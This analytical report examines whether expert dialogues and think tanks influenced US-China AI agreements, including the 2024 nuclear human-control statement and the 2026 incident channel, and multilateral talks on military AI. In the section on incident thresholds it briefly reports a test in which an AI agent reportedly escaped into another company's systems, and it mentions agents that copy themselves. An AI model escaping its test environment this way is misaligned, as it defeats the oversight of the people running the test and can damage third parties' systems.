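- On 29 July 2022 the three Western nuclear powers submitted a working paper to a United Nations conference. In France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they promised human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions, and called this "long-standing policy". The paper does not mention AI.
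- Later in 2022 the Pentagon published its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. According to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024), it required human involvement in all critical decisions about using nuclear weapons.
- In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced that he would seek a global accord against letting AI authorise nuclear use without a human in the loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.
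- Before the Woodside summit of November 2023, news reports said that Washington wanted an agreement with China on this point, or at least a formal dialogue about it, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Bonnie Glaser, a specialist on China, confirmed the White House's interest in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).
- On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments, as The Japan Times (2024) reported.
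- On 14 May 2024 the two governments held their AI meeting in Geneva.
- In September 2024 about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text on military AI that included human control of nuclear weapons. China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

Some accounts trace the Lima statement to the Geneva dialogue, but the evidence is thin. AI Safety in China, for example, writes that the dialogue "produced an agreement later that year". But Sullivan himself writes that the session had no significant results, although both sides identified risks that needed more work.

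China may even have rejected the idea at the Geneva talks. In June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Beijing had refused limits on AI in its nuclear forces, citing Tarun Chhabra, who had co-led the American delegation. But the newspaper quotes him only on the American position and the hope that every country would adopt it, so the rejection is its paraphrase. The delegates may also have lacked the authority to accept, since the White House list of agencies at the talks includes no defence ministry from either side. The talks were probably one step in a longer negotiation.

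### Did the experts have the idea first?

There is strong evidence that the experts in the unofficial talks did not have the principle of human control before Washington did. The American government called the principle long-standing in July 2022, 20 months before Brookings published the experts' agreement. Private discussions may have begun earlier, but nobody has shown that they led to the American policy. Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief when it published the Nuclear Posture Review, so the dialogue may well have taken the principle from the Pentagon.

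In China, by contrast, experts had accepted the principle of human control of nuclear weapons by April 2024, seven months before Xi did, according to the American team. This evidence is moderately good because it comes from a dated document, but only the American team published that document.

Chinese officials had also taken a similar position. According to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said in March 2024 that countries should keep relevant weapon systems "under human control at all times". He did not explicitly apply this to nuclear launches. Still, Beijing's position was closer to the 2024 statement than its refusals that year suggest.

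### Did Chinese officials hear of it from the experts?

Chinese officials probably knew about the dialogue, since the two institutes sent summaries to government departments. But outsiders do not know whether any of these private summaries covered the nuclear principle, who read them, or whether a leader commented on them. There is almost no evidence that the dialogue changed what Chinese officials thought about nuclear weapons.

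Officials also had other ways to learn of the idea. Dean made his request in public, and according to an opinion piece in The Hill, Biden raised the issue with Xi at Woodside in November 2023. But officials could have learned from a Tsinghua report that Chinese specialists saw no trap in the proposal, which they could not have learned from an American request.

### Do officials confirm the link?

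No official who worked on the statement seems to have publicly credited track 2. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan how Beijing had come to change its position, he replied that he could not speak to China's decision-making, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He added that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did, and left the reporters "to fill in the gaps".

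Sullivan later gave a fuller account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), where he describes the statement as the product of "more than a year of negotiation" between governments. He calls track 2 talks valuable in the same article but does not connect them with the statement, and he insists that nothing can replace official talks. This is the best testimony available, and it counts somewhat against Shanahan's claim. However, Sullivan has as much reason to credit diplomats as Shanahan has to credit experts, and he may not have known what persuaded the Chinese.

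The Chinese foreign ministry's summary does not explain the decision either. Sun Chenghao, who belongs to the Tsinghua team and would benefit if the unofficial talks were credited, describes the statement as following the official talks in Geneva. He calls track 2 a "supplementary channel" for future work. China's silence is weak evidence either way, because part of the appeal of track 2 is that governments can deny using it. Officials sometimes admit using it, as Sarah Beran did about the military talks, but NPR quotes no similar statement from her about nuclear weapons.

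### Would Beijing have agreed anyway?

The statement would probably have come about without unofficial talks, though this is the least certain of the four answers. Washington had sought such a statement for well over a year and had asked for it in public. The promise was also easy to make. Paul Scharre of CNAS called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" (Keaten 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*), and Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anybody handing nuclear weapons over to AI. The Washington Times reported that by June 2024 Kurt Campbell, the Deputy Secretary of State, thought China might discuss AI even though it was reluctant to discuss the size of its arsenal.

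Even a commitment that requires little of a country can be hard to obtain. Sullivan writes that the Chinese are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would have to depart from Moscow's position. Jeremy Chan, an analyst at the Eurasia Group consultancy, told GZERO Media that China might hold back because Washington would not promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The Diplomat argued that the idea had never attracted Beijing as a bargaining point. The United States had already made the commitment itself, so China could not expect to gain it in exchange for signing.

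Given these obstacles, something besides official pressure may have helped, but the Track 2 talks do not explain the timing well. The experts had agreed by April 2024, yet China apparently said no in May and did not sign in Seoul in September, so their agreement was not enough by itself. It may have been one of several things Beijing needed before it could accept, along with the Geneva meeting and Biden's approaching departure, which gave both presidents a last chance to agree on something. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what changed between September and November.

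### Idea, acceptance and wording

Track 2 talks could have contributed to the statement by inventing the idea, making it acceptable in Beijing, or supplying the wording. They almost certainly did not invent the idea, at least on the American side.

Unofficial talks may have helped make the idea acceptable. Experts who meet for years can persuade each other that a proposal is sincere, and this could have reduced the general suspicion that Sullivan describes. They could do much less about Russia's objections or the American refusal to rule out first use. Shanahan's claim is most plausible in this limited form, which is close to NPR's paraphrase, but it lacks conclusive evidence, such as a Chinese official saying that the experts' discussions made a difference.

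The wording offers a more interesting clue.

| Text | What humans should control |
|---|---|
| Western working paper, July 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions |
| Hass and Kahl's summary, April 2024 | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Seoul text, September 2024 | "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons |
| American and Chinese summaries, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

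The Western paper's promise of human control covers the information that reaches a leader, the decision to use nuclear weapons and the carrying out of the order. A government that wanted to use AI in its warning systems could have good reason to avoid such a broad promise. China did not sign the Seoul text, which is similarly broad, though it may have had other objections to it. Two months later, China accepted a sentence about the decision alone, which is much closer to what the experts had agreed.

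Negotiators could easily have come up with the narrower wording themselves. "The decision to use nuclear weapons" is an ordinary phrase, and American officials already spoke in similar terms. In Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*, Dean promised that the United States would never leave "a decision on nuclear employment" to AI. A historian would need a draft from the negotiations, or a memo that passed the experts' sentence to the people who wrote the statement, to show that the governments borrowed the experts' words.

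Andrew Forrest's claim that the statement came from a "common glossary" is even weaker. The two teams define "meaningful human control" differently, and Biden and Xi left "human control" undefined, so they did not have to choose between the definitions.

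## What did think tanks contribute to the US–China AI talks of 2026?

Experts published many proposals under their own names before the US–China agreements of 2026, so outsiders can compare the two without access to government records. The closest match is the AI incident channel of September 2026, which experts in both countries had recommended. But officials in Washington were already exploring such a channel around the time of the May summit, and no official seems to have credited an institute with it. On most other subjects, the governments agreed on something vaguer than the experts wanted or announced nothing.

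### Proposals around the Beijing summit

Chinese experts were asking for official talks before Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called on the two governments to revive their AI dialogue, speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to AI Safety in China. In February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. More detailed proposals followed in the week of the visit.

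Xiao Qian of CISS published her proposals on 12 May. She thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic and suggested narrow steps. The two countries could hold technical exchanges on evaluating the safety of AI models, run joint or parallel scenario exercises, discuss terms and risk categories, and set up ways to communicate about AI incidents. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had used scenarios and compared terms for years, so she was partly asking officials to adopt its methods.

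Xiao wanted communication about incidents because a malfunction can look like an attack. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers might trace the intrusion to the United States but be unable to tell whether Washington had ordered it. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it.

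Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, suggested building on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle and taking it to the United Nations. Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so Russia would be harder to persuade. In the June report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun also proposes that the two governments break nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps and look for the specific risks at each step. On military matters generally, he recommends that they deepen principles they already share before attempting "substantive military dialogues".

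Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, proposed exchanges on incident reporting, model testing and deepfake detection, as well as mechanisms for crisis communication and early warning. She also set two conditions. China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments or compliance rules that Washington defined alone, and governments should not cite AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. An American negotiator could probably learn more from these conditions than from her topics, which overlap with many other lists.

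American experts named similar dangers, as Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman did on the Brookings podcast in July. Singer wanted the governments to start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, and compared such tests to the crash tests cars undergo before sale.

CISS published its report in June, after the summit, but Xiao's essay in it describes Trump's visit as still to come, so the report cannot show how she reacted. She asks for stronger communication about major AI incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber stability.

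### Proposals for the September talks

Bessent said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the governments were planning them for September. The delay gave experts more time to write for talks they knew were coming.

On 3 September, about two weeks before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York, Xiao published a fuller plan. She borrowed three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as harm to employment. She considered misuse the most promising subject for early cooperation. The governments could identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists"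 of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A joint technical working group could meet regularly to discuss malfunctions, testing and the responsible release of models.

For emergencies, she recommended starting with designated contact points between the relevant agencies and turning them into a more formal mechanism later. She recommended this because both governments still had to build up their own capacity, and much of the knowledge about advanced AI was in companies and universities.

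Xiao also said that Beijing had not yet publicly set out an agenda or specific objectives, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed items. Her remark suggests that she was not simply repeating a published government position, though Chinese diplomats may have had a private agenda.

In the United States, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper by Godek and Elmgren for IAPS, proposed a standing mechanism, apparently also in September. The paper draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it.

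The precedent is mixed, since China cancelled meetings under this agreement after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, warns that political crises have ended many dialogues between the two countries and that mechanisms that exist on paper can go unused.

### What the governments agreed

The White House published the results of the September summit late on 25 September. The most important, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), were that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.

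China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but the two may overlap. If a Chinese military drone malfunctioned near an American ship, for example, officers could use the military line, the AI line or both.

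The results of the November meeting in Shenzhen are less definite, because they come mainly from what American officials told reporters. Trump told NBC News that he and Xi thought it good to have guardrails for AI, at least minimal ones. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish news report. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls this an agreement but adds that there was no effective framework yet. The presidents were still far apart in public on the same day, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

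Bessent announced the pledge on military AI the next day in an interview with CNBC. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in two ways. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later he said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different promises. Suppose a general orders an attack, and a drone in that attack selects and strikes a target on its own. The strike is consistent with Bessent's second version, because a human launched the operation, but it violates the first, because no human was involved in the decision to strike that target. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

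### How closely the results match the proposals

| Proposal | Author and date | Official outcome | Evidence of a link beyond resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revive the official AI dialogue | Zhao Hai, January 2026 | Agreed in May; talks in September | None public; alarm over a new model came in between |
| Communicate about AI incidents | Xiao Qian, 12 May; Cai Cuihong, 14 May | Channel agreed in September | None public; American officials were already exploring one in spring |
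| Standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents | Godek and Elmgren, apparently September | Super Intelligence Dialogue and incident channel, September | None public; the governments had already planned talks |
| Emergency contact points between agencies | Xiao, 3 September | No contact points announced | None public |
| Extend human control beyond nuclear weapons | Sun Chenghao, May and June | Pledge on military AI, reported in November | None public; the pledge is broader and vaguer |
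| Discuss tests for extreme risks | Singer, May; Xiao Qian, May and September | No programme announced | None public |
| Avoid new restrictions just before talks | Xiao, 3 September | New American chip restrictions three days before Shenzhen | The outcome was the opposite |

The table shows that experts published recommendations similar to several things their governments later agreed on, but not that any official read them. Chinese experts may have sent the same ideas to ministries in confidential reports, and American experts may have explained them in briefings, but neither route has left evidence that outsiders can check.

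The experts and the governments may also have reached similar conclusions independently, because both were responding to the same event. Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials in Washington in the spring of 2026. CICIR, which belongs to China's Ministry of State Security, cited Mythos in its essay of 13 May as an example of how fast AI was advancing.

The dates also do little to support the experts' case. OODA Loop's *U.S. and China Pursue Guardrails to Stop AI Rivalry* summarises a press report from the week before the May summit that both governments were weighing official AI talks. Xiao's article appeared on 12 May, the day before the visit began, so it came too late to have prompted the governments to consider those talks. Her article of 3 September came too late to have inspired the plan for talks that month, though it could have influenced the details.

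Similar wording can even result from a government's influence on a think tank. CICIR's essay described AI as an area in which the two countries needed "constructive strategic stability". At the summit the leaders adopted the vision of "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Fudan University (2026). CICIR may have supplied the phrase, but it is at least as likely that an institute so close to the leadership already knew what Xi was going to say.

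Sun's proposal on human control matches Bessent's account more closely in form than in content. Sun had advised the governments to extend a principle they already shared rather than rush into substantive military talks, and Bessent reported a principle without substantive detail. But Sun wanted to extend the principle only to other strategic systems, whereas Bessent's account covers military decisions in general.

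The general idea had also been available for years. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on human oversight of AI-enabled weapons by 2020, and both governments had published policies on autonomous weapons by the end of 2022. The pledge could therefore have come from either source, or from someone who thought it was a sensible pledge for two presidents to make.

### Where the incident channel could have come from

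Officials did not need think tanks to suggest a hotline for discussing AI emergencies with Beijing, because hotlines are among the oldest ideas in crisis diplomacy. Washington and Moscow set one up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, the US Secretary of Defense, called it "invaluable in major crises". The American and Chinese governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998, and their defence ministries have had their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008.

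The idea of a special line for AI also predates 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that at Woodside in November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two capitals needed "a red phone for AI in case of emergencies". If that is accurate, Xi favoured the idea well before the 2026 proposals. But the only known AI agreement from that summit was to hold a dialogue, so the newspaper may have been describing that dialogue more vividly.

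Outside experts had also argued for crisis communication about AI, including hotlines, in an earlier Lawfare article, apparently published in 2024. The article quotes the scientists who signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing that year and says that governments need ways to contain AI accidents as well as prevent them.

American officials took up the idea themselves after Mythos appeared. According to Berkowitz, Bessent concentrated on creating the line when he met Chinese officials on the weekend before the September summit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that American officials announced plans for the line before the two presidents met.

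The 2026 papers therefore probably did not create the channel. Think tanks' years of articles and meetings may well have made the idea familiar, so that officials on both sides could accept it quickly once they wanted it. Carol Weiss called this kind of influence "enlightenment". But the long history of hotlines also made the idea familiar, and no public evidence separates the two effects.

If the governments adopt detailed rules that an institute published first, researchers will have more reason to suspect that officials used its work. Any official might think of a hotline, but fewer would think of matching contact points in several agencies, or of a list of AI failures that require an alert.

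### Trade negotiators and "super intelligence"

Bessent's Treasury and He Lifeng's trade negotiators handled the talks, and the American members of the dialogues had few known contacts among them. But Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, co-chaired the American side of the CPIFA dialogue in February 2025, and CISS does research for China's finance ministry, among others. The experts could have passed ideas to the negotiators through these connections, but there is no public sign that anyone did.

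Bessent's stated aim was also narrower than most experts'. He wanted talks "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. The experts shared that concern, but many also wanted to discuss systems that malfunction or escape control. The September agreement is closer to the experts' position, because a dialogue about "risks and benefits" could cover all of these subjects, though it might not cover any of them in depth.

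The same officials had to manage the disputes that Xiao wanted to keep away from the talks. She had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and noted that Bessent himself had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Washington did not follow her advice. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The presidents still discussed AI when they met.

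The vocabulary is another reason to doubt the experts' influence. Trump argued that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and the White House says that China agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. Specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that would far surpass human abilities. In Trump's sense, the failure of an image-recognition program in a missile could be an "SI incident", even though specialists would not call such a program superintelligence.

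A negotiator can fix this by writing that "SI" means all AI for the purposes of the agreement. But even after American and Chinese experts had compared definitions for seven years, the leaders introduced a new ambiguity into the name of their dialogue. The pledge on military AI is just as ambiguous, although the glossaries had already shown where the two countries' definitions differ.

The glossaries could still be useful. Presidents rarely negotiate technical definitions in person, and the officials who write the channel's rules may still need them. So far, though, the governments have chosen political language over the experts' language wherever outsiders can compare the two.

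### After the summits

Institutes commented quickly on each round of diplomacy. In the week after Trump left Beijing, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collected specialists' opinions on what it called the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Fudan's AI governance centre was more hopeful, saying in its 25 May assessment that the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue.

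On 25 September, as Xi's visit to Washington ended, CSIS scheduled a live discussion of what the presidents had agreed (*Trump-Xi 2026 Summits*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology published its analysis the same day, describing the summit as ending "without a formal AI agreement". A few hours later, the White House released its list of outcomes, which included the dialogue and the incident channel. The institute's main argument, that the two capitals "need a habit of talking", did not depend on whether the summit had produced a formal agreement. But the episode shows that outside experts may know little about a negotiation even on the day it ends.

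Chinese institutes also explained the results to foreign journalists. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization told the Associated Press that the emphasis on "working-level engagement" and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Such comments are useful to readers abroad, but they interpret an agreement that officials had already made.

### What officials still have to settle

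The governments have not said publicly which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Xiao's September list is a possible starting point. It includes major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, significant AI-enabled cyberattacks, large failures that affect critical infrastructure, and newly discovered vulnerabilities. Reporting vulnerabilities would be especially sensitive, because a government that reports a weakness in a widely used AI system also tells its rival how to attack it.

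An incident Xiao cites shows how hard it would be to set a threshold. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Xiao, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so Washington might see no reason to alert Beijing. Chinese officials might disagree, since the same agent could have entered a Chinese network, and they might want the technical details to protect their own companies.

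Speed is also unsettled. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that officials must give 48 hours' notice to arrange a call on the Defense Telephone Link. An AI agent that is copying itself or attacking a network could do most of its damage in that time. The paper also says that staff on existing lines lack the expertise to judge how serious an AI incident is, and that the two governments share no definitions or procedures for such an emergency.

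Even a fast line with good rules fails if one side won't answer it. China did not answer American calls after US bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. It also did not use the Defense Telephone Link during Pelosi's visit or the balloon crisis. An AI channel could fail in the same way if China treats silence as protest, or if the United States sends alerts that China regards as accusations.

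Institutes may be able to help most with staffing. If the American end of the line is at the Treasury, the person who answers will probably need quick advice from CAISI or from the company whose model has failed. A Chinese official on the economic side of He's team would need similar help from a laboratory or university. Experts who have met for years could tell both governments who on the other side understands the technology, but neither government seems to have announced who will operate the channel.

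## How do research institutes supply multilateral AI negotiations?

Outside experts have more to explain in multilateral AI negotiations than in talks between the United States and China, whose governments have their own laboratories and intelligence services. A small country's mission in Geneva may have one or two diplomats covering all disarmament subjects, and no engineer. Nakamitsu (2025), the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, recalled in *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* that in 2023 AI was "still relatively new to many States".

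Experts can also get closer to the negotiators at UN talks, which often let institutes speak during sessions or hold events nearby. By contrast, no institute attends meetings between American and Chinese officials. The best documented example of this access is the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) mentions four main channels for outside expertise. Experts joined national delegations, sat on panels at the chair's invitation, spoke at side events, or answered open calls for contributions on the convention's website.

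In the same report, the states recognised the "valuable contribution" of experts from universities, industry and civil society, but did not specify who contributed what. This is still more official credit than any institute seems to have received for the American–Chinese agreements.

### Groups of governmental experts

The name "group of governmental experts" can mislead, because many of the people who speak in the Geneva group are diplomats with instructions from their capitals. Any party to the convention may attend, and the group negotiates its reports line by line and adopts them by consensus. The UN groups on cybersecurity, which R. David Edelman knows from his time in government, were smaller. About 15 to 25 governments each sent an expert, and the experts met in private to write a report for the whole UN membership.

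Edelman compares track 2 with the cybersecurity groups because governments can ignore the results of both. He said on the Brookings podcast that governments can walk away or "choose to pick up some of it or not". In 2015, the experts in one cybersecurity group agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017.

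### A panel for the talks on autonomous weapons

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) began work in March 2017, eight months before the Geneva group first met formally. Germany's foreign ministry funded it. The Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, which advises the German government and parliament, organised it with the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, which does research for the Pentagon. According to iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), the panel was independent and had no official role in the talks. Its engineers, lawyers, ethicists and military analysts planned to meet seven times in Berlin over two years. They kept individual remarks confidential, as in most track 2 dialogues, but published the conclusions they agreed on.

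That report, published in the month of the group's first meeting, explains machine learning to diplomats and then applies it to the steps by which a military selects and attacks a target. An error in one step can carry over into all the later ones. The panel also found that a commander needs a weapon to behave predictably in order to use it lawfully, but that an enemy who can predict the weapon's behavior can also deceive it. For example, if a drone always ignores vehicles marked as ambulances, the enemy may paint red crosses on its trucks.

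iPRAW had several ways into the formal process. The 2018 report lists it among the participants, alongside universities and other institutes. It presented its third report at a side event on 9 April 2018, the day that year's talks opened, according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). In 2019 a member of iPRAW addressed the group directly and asked it to stop trying to separate "autonomous" from "automated" weapons. She or he described two systems that both select and attack targets without human intervention. One shoots down incoming shells. The other also fires back at the place the shells came from. People can control the first through its design and by supervising it, but before the second fires back, somebody needs to find out whether there are civilians around the enemy gun. The same technical function therefore requires different kinds of human control.

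iPRAW defined human control as understanding the situation and being able to intervene, both when engineers design a weapon and when soldiers use it. It turned this definition into recommendations to states in its *Concluding Report* (2018) and revised them in *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021).

Two passages in official texts resemble the panel's work. In November 2017 iPRAW warned that the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" may give a false impression of "intention and purpose". Nine months later the Geneva group agreed that states should not anthropomorphise the technology (treat it as human). The timing is consistent with iPRAW's influence, but many roboticists had given the same warning. The states also ignored the panel's proposal to say "computational methods" instead of AI.

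The other resemblance is on human control. A draft discussed in Varella (2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and iPRAW had stressed for years that control depends on context. But iPRAW told the group in 2019 that most states already considered human control important. The British organisation Article 36 had promoted "meaningful human control" since 2013, and the Pentagon's own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft's wording looks like a compromise between the two. Germany, which funded iPRAW, and France had proposed a political declaration in 2017, before iPRAW made most of its recommendations. The panel may therefore have strengthened an idea that its sponsor already favoured.

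iPRAW wanted states to go further and regulate the weapons, and on this they have mostly held back. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

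By this stage some institutes were basing their advice on the states' text. SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, advised governments that want an agreement on autonomous weapons to build on the group's draft, whatever forum they choose.

Institutes can also lose access to the talks. In November 2023 Russia delayed agreement on the rules of procedure at the annual meeting of the CCW parties for more than a day. According to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), the states then had to meet informally, which kept observers and civil society out of the few substantive sessions. Varella recorded that in 2025 the group's chair held most online consultations separately for states and observers. An institute that relies on speaking at meetings may therefore lose its audience at short notice, unless it has a member in a national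 delegation.

### A commission created by a foreign ministry

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023, at the first of the REAIM summits on the same subject. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, served as its secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission, which had 17 other members and 31 expert advisers. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) thanks the Dutch and South Korean governments for their support and names other backers, including the British foreign ministry and Brookings.

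The commission's members had many links to other dialogues and to governments. The commissioner Stuart Russell had co-convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Zeng Yi had belonged to a Chinese delegation in the CPIFA dialogue. One adviser, Adam Hepworth, was a serving lieutenant colonel, and the Australian Department of Defence (2025) described his appointment as an opportunity for its army "to have a seat at the table". The governments of Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain also commented on drafts. The commission called the last round of comments a "silent procedure", which recalls the diplomatic practice of treating a text as accepted unless somebody objects. The commissioners say that the report reflects their independent judgment, but the governments most interested in the subject had a chance to object before it was published.

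The report's main idea is "responsibility by design", which means that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into an AI system from the start and maintain them until they retire it. If a military waits until a targeting system is finished before asking its lawyers, it may find that operators can't see on the screen why the system chose a target. Changing that would be much cheaper at the design stage.

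The commission used the UN as well as the summits to reach officials. GC REAIM sent a paper to the UN when the General Assembly invited views on military AI under resolution 79/239, but the paper contained no concrete proposals because members were still debating them. After the report came out in September 2025, the commission and the Dutch government presented it in New York on 16 October, alongside a meeting of the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025).

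The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced the clearest evidence of an outside group's work in any of these negotiations. In the final text, states "take note" of the commission's report by name, which in diplomatic usage acknowledges a document without approving it. A later paragraph invites states to develop a "responsible by design" approach, which is almost exactly the commission's phrase.

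*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, compared the two texts and found that the states had taken up the commission's three general principles but only two of its five core recommendations. The 2018 Geneva report helps explain which recommendations they chose.

| Core recommendation, 2025 | In the 2026 summit text? | Agreed in Geneva in 2018, for autonomous weapons? |
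|---|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethics and international law | Yes | Yes |
| Adopt national policies that keep humans responsible, supported by training and testing | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| Make human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons legally binding | No | No |
| Set up a permanent dialogue on military AI | No | No |
| Create a central network of experts | No, though it suggests regional centres and knowledge-sharing hubs | No |

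The states therefore accepted for military AI in general roughly what they had already accepted for autonomous weapons, and left out the demands that would have required spending or limited their freedom of action. The nuclear recommendation was the least likely to succeed. According to Just Security, China refused to support the 2024 summit text mainly because of its sentence on human involvement in nuclear decisions. RSIS notes that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against a General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. The commission is also inconsistent in its wording. It asks for an agreement "at a legally binding level" but then says national policy declarations would be enough, although these are not normally binding.

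Even the milder text attracted fewer supporters than its predecessors. Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed it by late February, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 text. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. The United States and China are not on the list, but all six governments that commented on the commission's drafts are. The low number may have little to do with the commission. Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) cites delegates who said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint statements.

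Unlike most track 2 dialogues, the commission had a government that wanted its ideas and could introduce them. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first two summits and sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. This helped the commission's findings reach officials easily, but it makes the commission's own contribution hard to isolate. Dutch diplomats could have proposed "responsible by design" themselves, but the commission's endorsement let them present the phrase as the conclusion of experts from many countries.

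### Think20 and the G20

Think20, the G20's official forum for think tanks, has a more regular place in diplomacy than iPRAW or the commission. It began in 2012 under Mexico's presidency. Each year, institutes in the country that holds the G20 presidency run it, usually with support from their government and other sponsors. Task forces publish short policy briefs, several of them on AI in recent years, and the organisers give the presidency a joint statement before the leaders meet.

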